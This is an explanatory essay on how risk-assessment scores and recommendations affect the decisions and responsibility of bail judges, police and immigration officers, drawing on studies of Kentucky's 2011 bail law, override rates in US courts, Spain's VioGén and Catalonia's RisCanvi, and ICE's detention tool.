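# How Algorithmic Recommendations Shift Responsibility Away from Human Decision Makers

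## What does it mean for a recommendation to shift responsibility?

Courts, child-welfare agencies and employers use algorithms to advise the people who make decisions about others. These algorithms are fixed procedures that turn recorded facts about a case into a prediction and often a recommendation. The person keeps the final say and usually remains the legal decision maker. Economists, psychologists and lawyers have studied how the advice affects that person's choices, and they disagree about the main danger. Some worry that people defer to advice they should question, while others worry that people reject advice that is better than their own judgment. Still others argue that a person and an algorithm together can do better than either alone. All of these researchers need to explain how much of the decision still belongs to the person who makes it.

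Bail calls in Kentucky are a simple example. Within 24 hours of a defendant's booking, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and phones a judge. The officer describes the charges and the incident and gives the risk level as low, moderate or high. Within a few minutes, and without the defendant on the line, the judge decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the decisions judges made on these calls between 2011 and 2013. From June 2011, under a new state law, a low or moderate level came with a recommendation to release the defendant without money bail. Judges could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

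The judge had the same legal power before and after the law. Whether any responsibility shifted depends on what "responsibility" means.

### Influence, blame and the sense of responsibility

Responsibility can mean influence over the outcome, that is, whether the defendant would have gone home if the officer had read out something different. It can also mean the blame or legal liability that other people impose afterwards, or the decision maker's own sense of having been responsible. Lawyers and philosophers add role responsibility, the duties that come with a post. The judge keeps those duties throughout, so role responsibility is little help in working out who shaped the decision.

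Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, put a number on the first meaning. They ask how unpredictable a person's action remains to someone who already knows the system's output:

Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the person's action, Y is the system's output, and H is entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. A value of 1 means that the person acts independently of the system, and 0 means that the output completely determines the action. For example, a judge who receives "release" and "detain" recommendations equally often, and departs from one in ten of each kind, gets a value of about 0.47. The formula measures agreement regardless of its cause, so a judge who would have made exactly the same decisions without the algorithm also gets 0.47.

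In two laboratory experiments with simple classification aids, Douer and Meyer found that people's ratings of their own contribution closely followed their measured contribution. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better aid. They relied on it less than they should have and took on more responsibility than was optimal.

A risk assessment can become a ground for criticising a decision it did not influence. In November 2021 a driver killed six people at a Christmas parade in Waukesha, Wisconsin, and attention turned to the $1,000 bail on which the suspect had recently left custody. The Milwaukee County District Attorney's Office (2021) called its own bail request inappropriately low and faulted it for, among other things, being inconsistent with the defendant's risk assessment. But the prosecutor who made the request had never seen the assessment, because nobody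 had uploaded it to the case system, according to WUWM's *Milwaukee DA blames human error for low bail in previous case* (2021). She was in the middle of a jury trial, looked up the previous bail of $500 and doubled it. Albright cites the case as a sign that departing from an algorithm's advice exposes a decision maker to more blame, but this prosecutor could not have chosen to depart from advice she had not seen.

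People can also lose influence over a decision without feeling less responsible for it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A simulated AI system either left all six possible actions available or greyed out unsafe ones so that four, two or one remained. The researchers rigged the last emergency so that every participant saw a crash. They found no detectable difference in how responsible people reported feeling with two options rather than six. Only those with a single option felt less responsible. The participants were novices and the drone was simulated, so the result may not apply to professionals, but it is a reason not to treat a reviewer's sense of responsibility as proof of control.

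People's sense of responsibility can also shift on its own. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to imagine working in a two-member bank team whose loan decisions turned out to be discriminatory. Those with an AI teammate rated their own responsibility at 47.81 out of 100, compared with 40.81 for those with a human teammate, although the task was identical. The effect is small and comes from an imagined scenario, but it runs against the common assumption that people will always use a machine to excuse themselves. These ratings are considered judgments, which can differ from what people feel in the moment. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) measured both and found that participants had no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they gave a computer.

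### From a score to a recommendation

A risk score is a number or level that ranks a case by the predicted chance of a bad outcome. In Kentucky, staff at the state's pretrial agency fitted a statistical model to past cases and turned the result into a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions with points attached. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points. A past failure to appear in court on a felony or misdemeanour, earlier misdemeanour convictions, and the lack of a verified local address for the past year each added two. A defendant with all four had 13 points. The judge heard only the risk level, which was low for totals of 0 to 5, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 to 24.

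A recommendation is an explicit suggestion of an action. Those points don't include one for the judge, so somebody has to decide which scores it goes with. Kentucky's legislators recommended no money bail for every score below 14. The defendant with 13 points would lose that recommendation with one more point for having no verified means of support.

Where to draw the line was a policy decision. About 90 percent of cases fell below it, while judges had been releasing only about a third of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a state satisfied with existing practice would have drawn the line at 4, using the same predictions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, makes the same point about any statistical model. The raw output is a probability, such as a 35 percent chance of reoffending, and the model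 does not determine whether 35 percent is "high". Lowering the line catches more dangerous people but also wrongly flags more harmless ones.

Albright describes four settings for decision systems, ranging from no algorithm to rules that dictate the outcome. A default, an outcome that takes effect unless someone changes it, belongs between a recommendation and full automation.

| Arrangement | What the person gets | If the person does nothing |
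|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | The facts of the case | No decision |
| Score | The facts and a risk level | No decision |
| Recommendation | The facts, usually a risk level, and a suggested action | No decision |
| Default | An outcome already in place, with a chance to change it | The preset outcome takes effect |
| Full automation | No part in the individual case | The rule's outcome takes effect |

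Kentucky has used several of these. Before June 2011, officers could choose whether to mention the risk level. After that, they had to report it along with any recommendation. The state has also run a programme that automatically released low-level arrestees without bail. Albright (2025) estimated in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43 percent and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points.

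Policymakers who want to stop short of full automation usually ask for a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or make each decision that an automated system proposes. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define this human as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". They distinguish this from a human on the loop, who oversees the process, and from systems off the loop, which run without human involvement or oversight. If a default takes effect when the reviewer says nothing, the reviewer is at best on the loop by these definitions. Crootof and colleagues also call their own definition misleading because it directs attention to the last person in the chain and away from everyone else who shaped the result. In Kentucky, those other people would include the legislators who set the cutoff at 14.

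The last person to review a recommendation may have little power to prevent a bad outcome. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do it. The legal requirements for such reviewers are a separate matter and vary.

### Three routes of influence

The most familiar way a recommendation changes a decision is by providing new information. A judge who learns that people with similar records often miss court may revise a guess about whether this defendant will. If this were the only way, a recommendation would have no further effect on a judge who already knew the score behind it. Advice can also inform people by giving reasons, even when there is nothing to predict. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), people answered moral dilemmas after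 hearing scripted answers that went against common moral views. Answers from a supposed AI system, given with a sentence or two of justification, swayed participants about as much as a unanimous group of six people did. The supposed system's answers swayed them less without the justification.

A recommendation can also shift responsibility by changing the decision maker's incentives. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can see the mistake when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a Kentucky man arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay $7,500 bail. No one can know whether he would have turned up to court if released. This difference in visibility pushes decision makers towards harshness, and a recommendation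 can alter it by giving them reputational cover, which is protection from blame because they followed advice. Albright argues that this cover explains much of what happened in Kentucky. Pressure from voters may work in a similar way. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges in partisan elections, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after.

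The third route is workflow, which covers who has to act, how much time they have, what appears on the screen and how much effort it takes to disagree. Examples are the missing upload in Milwaukee and the greyed-out buttons in the drone experiment, where people with one option decided faster than everyone else. An agency can change behaviour by changing the workflow, without telling its staff anything new or altering the blame they face.

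Several psychological terms apply to more than one of these routes. Anchoring occurs when a figure or suggestion that a person has already seen pulls their own estimate toward it. Economists have found what looks like anchoring in sentencing, where clerical errors produced guideline sentences that were too high or too low and judges' sentences moved with them. Judges who followed the guideline to protect themselves from blame would have produced the same pattern, so the finding shows that the guideline influenced sentences but not by which route. Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong, so evidence for it has to come from cases where the advice was bad. Selective deference means following a recommendation for some kinds of people or cases and not for others with the same score.

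### The decisions and the research designs

Most of the evidence concerns four kinds of decisions. Bail judges set the conditions for releasing a defendant before trial. Sentencing judges choose the punishment after a conviction, weighing retribution and deterrence as well as risk. Child-welfare screeners decide which reports of suspected abuse should be investigated. Recruiters decide which applicants to interview or hire. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that most risk assessment tools now used in criminal justice rest on older statistical methods. They could identify only one real-world system built on advanced machine learning, which was at Pennsylvania's parole board. Findings about a twelve-question checklist may not hold for a modern AI system that writes out its reasons.

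To measure a recommendation's effect, researchers need to know what the same person would have decided without it. The cleanest method is a randomised trial, in which cases are chosen by chance to come with a score or recommendation. Because chance makes the two sets of cases alike on average, later differences between them are due to the advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count only one such field trial in the courts so far, with 1,891 cases. A trial can still understate an effect if the same judges handle both sets and carry habits from one to the other.

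Where no one has run a trial, researchers can use difference-in-differences, which compares how decisions changed in a group affected by a policy with how they changed in an unaffected group. The unaffected group is used to estimate what would have happened without the policy. Suppose that release without money bail rises by 20 percentage points among defendants who gain a recommendation and by 4 points among those who do not. The estimated effect is 16 points. This estimate is valid only if release rates in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount and nothing else affected just one group at the same time. The second condition is hard to meet for Kentucky's 2011 law, which made officers report the risk level as well as the recommendation, so Albright has to separate the effects of the two.

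The remaining design, regression discontinuity, compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. In Kentucky, defendants with 13 and 14 points are nearly alike, but judges receive a recommendation only for those with 13. A jump in release rates at the cut-off suggests that the recommendation caused it, unless something else changes there too. The label also switches from moderate to high at that score, so Albright compares the jump after the law with the jump before it, when the label changed at the cut-off but there was no recommendation. The result applies to defendants near the cut-off and is little evidence of how judges treat someone with a score of 2.

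## How often do people override the algorithm?

Counting overrides is the simplest way to find out whether people follow an algorithm's advice. It requires only a record of what the tool recommended and what the person did, not a trial or comparison group. The override rate is the share of recommendations of a given kind that people do not follow. Reported rates range from about 5 percent among Spanish police officers to about two thirds among some American judges. Some worry that people defer too much where the rate is low and reject good advice where it is high. But the override rate does not measure how much the advice changed people's decisions.

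### American judges

Most American courts that use pretrial risk tools leave judges free to reject the advice. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that judges vary widely in how often they follow it. When the tool recommended release, 15 percent of judges followed it less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent of the time. Judges who departed from the advice often penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did. A judge's area, previous occupation and age helped predict how often they followed the advice, but the characteristics the researchers observed left half of the variation unexplained.

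Judges who often followed the tool released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did. Yet recidivism rates did not differ between the defendants assigned to each group, and racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the judges who rarely follow the tool could release more people without affecting public safety. This conclusion assumes that the two groups of judges had similar defendants, and that the judges who rarely follow the tool would choose whom to release about as well as the others if they followed it more often.

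The departure rate in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, was at the high end of this range. In 2017 a federal judge hearing a lawsuit over cash bail found that the county's judges departed from the pretrial services department's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time. An appeals court agreed that the county's system violated the constitutional right to due process, because individual judges' bail decisions were arbitrary in practice.

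New York City judges also often override their pretrial assessment tool, at least in felony cases. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without bail for 79 percent of people charged with violent felonies, according to the group's *Release Assessment Report* (2025), and judges released 25 percent. Even if the tool had recommended release for everyone the judges released, they would have overridden 54 of every 79 release recommendations, or 68 percent. The same calculation gives minimums of 45 percent for nonviolent felonies and 15 percent for misdemeanours.

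In New Jersey, overrides often start with a request from the prosecutor. *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots*, a 2021 study of 372 hearings in two courts, found that prosecutors asked to depart from the recommended level of pretrial monitoring in 16 percent of cases. Judges granted most of these requests, which increased supervision. The study also found signs of reduced judicial review in 39 percent of cases, so some judges may have given little scrutiny to either the recommendation or the prosecutor's request.

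Later work in the state also found that judges leaned towards caution. Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025), in *Detention or Dissent*, studied 330 cases from detention hearings in a single courtroom that used the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used checklist, and describe departures from the tool as common. Judges detained most defendants or released them under the tightest monitoring, even in cases that the tool considered lower risk. Departures were linked to signs of danger, such as the number of alleged offences and whether the defendant was already under monitoring. Because these were detention hearings, the results don't describe typical arrests.

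Pennsylvania's judges have ignored their sentencing tool, which the state's sentencing commission introduced in July 2020. The tool adds up points for facts such as age and prior convictions, giving a total from 0 to 18, and sorts people into low, typical and high risk. After years of public criticism, the commission stopped showing judges the score. A judge now sees "Additional Information" if the person is at low or high risk, and "NA" otherwise. The first label is a suggestion to order a report on the person's background before sentencing.

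For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials about the tool. Of the 15 judges, only two said they regularly consulted it, and neither could recall it affecting a decision to order a report. The commission's own data showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached took part, but she thinks those who did were probably more familiar with risk tools than their colleagues, which would make their neglect of the tool more striking.

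In interviews, the judges most often said that the tool wasn't useful. They had settled habits about ordering reports, and nearly half found little in the reports that helped them. Several didn't know where the advice appeared on the form. One couldn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. About half worried that a formula ignores a defendant's humanity, and others mentioned racial bias or trusted their own experience more. Another objection was that a report can take 60 days or longer, and the defendant may spend that time in jail.

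Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms mattered less in judges' decisions not to use the tool than how the commission designed and publicised it. A slight majority of the judges supported using risk tools somewhere in the criminal process, and some were enthusiastic about a more detailed one their own county used. A judge who doesn't notice the advice hasn't really overridden it, and the same is true of the Milwaukee prosecutor who never saw the risk assessment.

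### Spanish police and prison staff

VioGén, which Spain's Interior Ministry introduced in 2007, estimates the risk that a man reported for abusing his partner will attack her again. A police officer fills in a questionnaire with the woman, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level that determines her police protection. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a 39-item version in which officers could raise the result by hand. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases.

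Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, repeats that number in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) and attributes it to research by Zurita Bayona. Eticas had no access to the system's data and didn't measure the rate itself. In 2024, officials were still saying that police accept the scores about 95 percent of the time, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report syndicated in The Star.

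The police no longer use the version of the tool that the 2014 study describes. In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, aimed at lethal violence, that could raise the risk level automatically. The number of cases at extreme risk rose, and the number at high risk almost doubled. A new version, VioGén-2, came into force in June 2025 under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). It lets officers raise the automatic level but not lower it, when they see signs of danger that the questionnaire doesn't cover.

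The evidence on RisCanvi, a statistical tool used in Catalonia's prisons, is weaker still. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter risk factors into a program that rates the risk of outcomes such as violent reoffending. About 100 "validators" review the ratings, which inform decisions about parole and temporary leave. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan justice department, as saying that the validators' decisions match the algorithm's in "95% of cases, if not more". This was his estimate, and he also confirmed that the tool had no external audit in its first eleven years.

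A later audit by Eticas, reported by Euronews (2024), put the number of people directly affected by RisCanvi at roughly 7,713 as of 2022. In the Ara article *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment*, the justice department said an external audit it commissioned in 2023 had found "a robust predictive capacity". Predictive accuracy doesn't show how often staff disagree with the tool, and the 95 percent figure still comes from Camps's estimate.

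| Setting and tool | Evidence | Advice | Reported departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail in Harris County, Texas; pretrial services' recommendations | Federal court finding, 2017 | Release | Up to 66% |
| Bail in the US; pretrial risk tool | Anwar and colleagues, published 2024 | Release | Over 60% for 15% of judges; under 30% for 22% of judges |
| Bail in New York City; Release Assessment | Data Collaborative for Justice, 251,917 arraignments, 2021–2023 | Release without bail | At least 68% for violent felonies, 45% for nonviolent felonies, 15% for misdemeanours |
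| Bail in two New Jersey courts; risk-based guidelines | *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots*, 372 hearings, published 2021 | Level of monitoring | Prosecutors sought them in 16% of cases; judges granted most |
| Detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom; Public Safety Assessment | Torres and colleagues, 330 cases, published 2025 | Release conditions or detention | Common |
| Sentencing in Pennsylvania; Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument | Pruss, 15 judges, published 2023 | Obtain more information | Nearly all judges ignored the tool |
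| Spanish police; VioGén | 2014 study, cited by Eticas | Risk level | 5% |
| Catalan prisons; RisCanvi | Official's estimate to AlgorithmWatch, around 2021 | Risk level | 5% or less |

### Why the rate does not measure influence

A recommendation can change many decisions even when people often reject it. For every 1,000 defendants in Kentucky, 900 got a recommendation of release without money bail, but judges had been releasing only 320 that way. If judges ignored the recommendations and kept releasing 320 people, all from among the 900, they would override 580 recommendations, or 64 percent.

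Now suppose the recommendation persuades the judges to release another 180 people, for a hypothetical total of 500. The tool has increased releases by more than half, but the judges still override 400 of the 900 recommendations, or 44 percent. Seen alone, that figure could suggest that they largely disregard the tool.

The useful comparison is with the disagreement that would have existed without any advice:

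Net effect of the advice = departures expected without it − departures with it

In the example, this is 64 − 44, or 20 percentage points (180 of the 900 recommended cases). Estimating how often judges would have departed from the recommendations without seeing them takes a trial or a comparison group, and the difference is only a net figure. If the advice led some judges to release more people and irritated others into releasing fewer, the two changes would partly cancel out.

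A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose officers accept the tool's level in 950 of 1,000 assessments. If they would have chosen the same level in 940 of those cases anyway, the tool changed only 10 decisions. If they would have chosen it in 600, the tool changed 350. The override rate is 5 percent in both cases. Eticas reads VioGén's 95 percent acceptance rate as a sign that officers are "delegating their agency onto the system". They may be, but the figure is equally consistent with officers agreeing with the tool because its questions cover the same warning signs they would have looked for.

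One way to measure an algorithm's influence is to ask people for their own prediction before showing them the algorithm's. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) did this in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, using an experimental machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Participants moved their predictions towards the algorithm's after seeing it. Agreement figures from working prisons record only the validator's final judgement, so they can't show whether the algorithm changed it.

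Official records also miss cases where people act on their disagreement before the tool produces its recommendation. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across the United States, many of them in Virginia. Officers there can formally override the state's pretrial tool if they justify it to the court in writing. Many workers also described informally changing the tool's inputs or outputs, sometimes without leaving a digital trace. For example, one factor is whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week, and one officer said he didn't care whether the job came with tax paperwork. An officer who thinks a score will be too harsh can read such a factor generously and then accept the result, and the record will show agreement. Spanish police and Catalan prison staff also supply the information behind their tools' ratings, so they could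 do the same, though I know of no evidence that they do.

Rules that limit overrides can also hide disagreement. Under VioGén-2, an officer who thinks the automatic level is too high can't lower it. If officers believed that 50 of 1,000 levels were too low and 150 were too high, they could record at most 50 overrides. The official override rate would be at most 5 percent, even though officers disagreed with 20 percent of the levels.

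A judge who has already decided on a strict condition and then cites a high score will appear to have followed the tool. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive pretrial conditions.

A score can also influence people whom the override rate doesn't cover. In 2018 a Spanish woman reported threats from her husband, and the police report rated the risk as low. AlgorithmWatch recounts that a judge then refused to stop him from seeing their two daughters, partly because of that rating. He killed both children seven months later. An override rate for police officers measures only how often they reject the rating, so it would not include the rating's effect on the judge.

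### What separates high rates from low ones

American judges and Spanish police differ in their tasks, their tools and the law they work under, so comparing their override rates in the table can't isolate the cause of the gap. Differences among people doing the same job are better evidence.

Professional independence makes frequent overrides possible. One Pennsylvania judge told Pruss that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But independence doesn't fully explain the overrides, because most of the judges in her study said they complied with the state's sentencing guidelines, which also limit their discretion. It also doesn't explain why the judges in the RAND study differed so much. Local habits may matter more. New York City's judges use the same tool, but their rate of agreement with it in nonviolent felony cases ranged from 39 percent in the least compliant borough to 72 percent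 in the Bronx, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025).

New York's judges have very little time for each decision, according to the behavioural design firm ideas42 (2021), but still override the algorithm often. ideas42 found that they weigh reasons for and against release and don't think in percentages. When asked how likely a defendant's return should be to justify release, one judge replied, "I have never thought about it that way." A VioGén report takes at least a couple of hours, yet officers rarely change the result. However, Eticas cites research suggesting that officers using VioGén become less willing to question the tool as their workload grows. Time pressure probably pushes people towards their easiest routine, which may be a familiar way of setting bail for an experienced judge and accepting the risk level already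 on the screen for a police officer.

The effort each choice takes fits the evidence better than time alone. In Pennsylvania, judges who followed the advice had to order a report and wait weeks for it, while ignoring it took no effort. Kentucky judges could reject a recommendation with a couple of words. Under VioGén-2, raising a woman's risk level creates work, because each level carries compulsory protection measures and a deadline for reassessment. The deadline is 30 days at medium risk, seven days at high risk and 72 hours at extreme risk. If officers can't provide all the measures, they have to notify whoever controls the resources and record the problem. None of these studies varied effort while holding everything else constant, so the effect of effort on overrides is plausible but unmeasured.

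Supervision can discourage overrides or encourage them, depending on which mistakes supervisors notice. Riley points out that pretrial officers make their changes outside the courtroom, out of public view, while judges decide in open court and face criticism if a released defendant commits a crime. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a 2020 Spanish court ruling against the Interior Ministry for failing to protect a woman who had reported her husband. VioGén had rated her risk as low, and Civil Guard officers overrode that rating, lowering it to "not appreciated" without investigating further. Under the 2025 rules, they could not have made that change.

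## Do judges follow recommendations for the information or for the cover?

Kentucky's June 2011 bail law lets researchers make a comparison that they cannot make with override rates. Pretrial officers could already tell judges a defendant's risk level. The law added a recommendation, but only for low- and moderate-risk defendants. If judges used the algorithm only for information, the recommendation should not have affected the decisions of those who already knew the risk level. Albright found that it changed their decisions a great deal, and she argues that judges were responding to the reputational cover that the legislature's advice gave them.

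A judge's reason for following a recommendation affects who is responsible for the decision. A judge who decides differently after learning something new about a defendant is still making the decision. But if the judge learned nothing new and released the defendant because legislators would share the blame, the legislators made part of that decision when they set the cutoff for recommending release.

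### What the recommendation added

Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions that district judges made between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013. The same facts produced the same score throughout that period, because Kentucky changed the points in its checklist at the start and didn't switch to a different tool until the end. The law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. Albright left those offences out so that the mix of arrested people wouldn't change at the same time as the recommendations.

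Her difference-in-differences comparison uses high-risk defendants as the unaffected group. Before the law, judges released 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards this share rose by about 15 percentage points (16 to 17 in her detailed results) relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of roughly half. The gap opened when the law took effect, and adding or removing controls for the charge, the judge, the county and the defendant's record barely changed it. The weak point is that her data cover less than three months before the law, which isn't long for checking that the two groups had been following similar trends.

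She also compares defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to grant release without money bail to defendants just below the line than to those just above it. The recommendation can't account for all of that gap, because the label also changes at the line, and fewer of the defendants below it had felony convictions (about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent just above). Both differences existed before the law, when the gap in release rates was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points. Among defendants with 14 points, judges released only 16 percent without money bail, so the increase is about 40 percent.

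These estimates could still be too high, because some judges may have started hearing the risk level only when the recommendation arrived. To find out how often this happened, Albright looked at the lower cut-off, between 5 and 6 points, where the risk level changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same.

| Cut-off | What changes there | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
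|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | Label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | Label, felony records and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

If a label has the same effect on every judge who uses it, judges must have been using it in about 80 percent of cases before the law, because 7.9 is 80 percent of 9.9. In the other 20 percent, the label was new. Albright assumes that the same share applies at the upper cut-off, which gives:

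Effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of the label

The label's effect can't be larger than 8.1 points, because 80 percent of it can't exceed the 6.5-point jump that existed before the law. The recommendation therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which Albright reports as a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient decisions. Albright's March 2024 draft put the increase at 50 percent, and that figure still appears in McKay's article about the study.

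The range of 30 to 40 percent understates the uncertainty because it was calculated as if the 80 percent were exact, and that number also comes from the short period before the law. If judges had been using the labels in only half of cases, the same arithmetic would put the bottom of the range at about zero.

Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had a score of zero, about 7 percent of all cases. They had no pending case, no previous convictions and no missed court dates, so a judge could tell they were low risk whether or not the officer said so. Yet after the law, the share of them that judges released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. New information about risk does not explain this increase well.

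Information may still explain part of the effect in other cases. The labels rank defendants but don't give the probability that any of them will miss court or be rearrested. A judge who hears that legislators want moderate-risk defendants released might conclude that "moderate" means a smaller risk than the judge had thought. Albright rules this out by assuming that the recommendation reveals only the label. That assumption is most plausible for first-time misdemeanour defendants and least plausible for people in the middle of the scale.

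### How cover can change a decision

Albright's model assumes that judges are protecting their reputations. Money bail may keep the defendant in jail, which has some cost for the judge because nobody can confirm that it was necessary. Releasing the defendant without money bail costs the judge nothing if the defendant behaves, and a great deal if the defendant commits a crime or misses court. If the defendant posts money bail and then commits a crime, the judge pays no price, because asking for money looks right in hindsight. The judge sets money bail when:

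c(detention) / c(misconduct) < P(misconduct) / P(detention)

Here c(detention) measures how bad it is for the judge to have someone in jail, and c(misconduct) measures how bad it is for the judge to have released someone who then causes trouble. P(misconduct) is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will cause trouble. P(detention) is the chance that a defendant who has to post money will stay in jail.

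Suppose P(detention) under money bail is 0.5, and the judge's loss is 1 for detention and 4 for misconduct. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for money bail and 4 times the risk of misconduct for release, so the judge sets money bail whenever that risk is above 12.5 percent.

Now suppose that a recommendation to release lowers the judge's penalty for a visible mistake from 4 to 2.5, because the legislature will take some of the blame. The threshold rises to 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 20 percent. A judge who would have required money bail from a defendant with a 15 percent risk before the law now releases that defendant without it, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

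The model predicts no change for high-risk defendants, who get no recommendation, and Albright found almost none. But her test compared two theories, one in which recommendations only inform judges and another in which they change the consequences of mistakes. The results count against the information theory, but they don't show that the consequence is blame, because anything else that made judges less inclined to ask low- and moderate-risk defendants for money would have produced the same pattern.

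Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. For example, a journalist reported that New York City judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Those judges were certainly passing on responsibility, but to a law that limited their choices, whereas Kentucky's recommendation did not limit judges' choices. Albright seems to have varied her wording. She credits "reputational cover" in the 2024 draft and refers to reduced liability in the April 2025 version. In an abstract on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where she works, she mentions neither and says only that recommendations may change the cost of certain decisions. Her data best support this broader claim.

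### The effect faded

The law's effect didn't last. Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, had studied the same law earlier, using more than a million criminal cases. Her abstract, in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), describes a significant change in bail setting that eroded as judges returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, and that more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016. Albright's data end in mid-2013, so her estimate covers the law's first two years.

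The law also changed bail much more than it increased releases. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63 to 67 percent, then fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years. Before the reform, judges released about a third of these defendants without money bail, so many of the others must have been paying to get out. For them, the recommendation saved money and perhaps some time in jail, but it didn't determine whether they were released.

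The simplest version of the cover theory does not easily explain why the law's effect faded, since the law stayed in force and should have kept protecting judges. Perhaps judges discovered that it protected them less than they had hoped. Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases, which would have given some judges a chance to find out whether blaming the legislature worked. Or judges may have paid attention to the law while it was new and then returned to their old habits, which is closer to Stevenson's own account. Kentucky also changed tools in July 2013, which makes the later years harder to interpret.

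Judges also responded very differently to the same protection, although all of them could have pointed to the statute if something went wrong. Some released more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others almost never did. The median judge did so for 37 percent, rejecting the recommendation nearly two thirds of the time. The law can't have been the only influence on their decisions, and a judge who believes in money bail gains little from being protected from blame for not using it.

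Stevenson and Doleac emphasize how judges get and keep their jobs. They contrast Kentucky, which elects its judges, with New Jersey, where the governor appoints them and two successive governors championed bail reform. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after it adopted a risk tool. The reform changed much more than the tool, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a recommendation gives useful cover when it protects a judge from the people who control the judge's career. A recommendation from legislators to release defendants may not do much to protect an elected judge from an opponent's campaign advertisement.

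### When the agency stops recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the opposite change to Kentucky's. Since 2012, its officers have used a computerised risk assessment when deciding whether to detain or release immigrants they have arrested. The tool could originally recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. In 2017 ICE stopped it from recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that releases then fell from around 10 percent of all decisions to around 5 percent.

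Officers could still release people after the change. But they followed recommendations to detain only slightly less often than before, so most of the people who lost a recommendation of release must have been detained instead. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who released someone against the tool's recommendation. Albright points out that ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time as its recommendations, so Hausman's result can't separate their effects as hers does. It is still a useful second case, from a different institution, of decisions moving so far toward the recommendation.

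As Hausman notes, ICE officers lack the prestige and independence of judges. A Kentucky judge who ignores a recommendation has to worry about voters only if something goes wrong. But when an ICE officer ignores one, a supervisor may reverse the decision before anyone knows how it would have turned out. The officer therefore has a reason to comply that has little to do with blame for a bad outcome.

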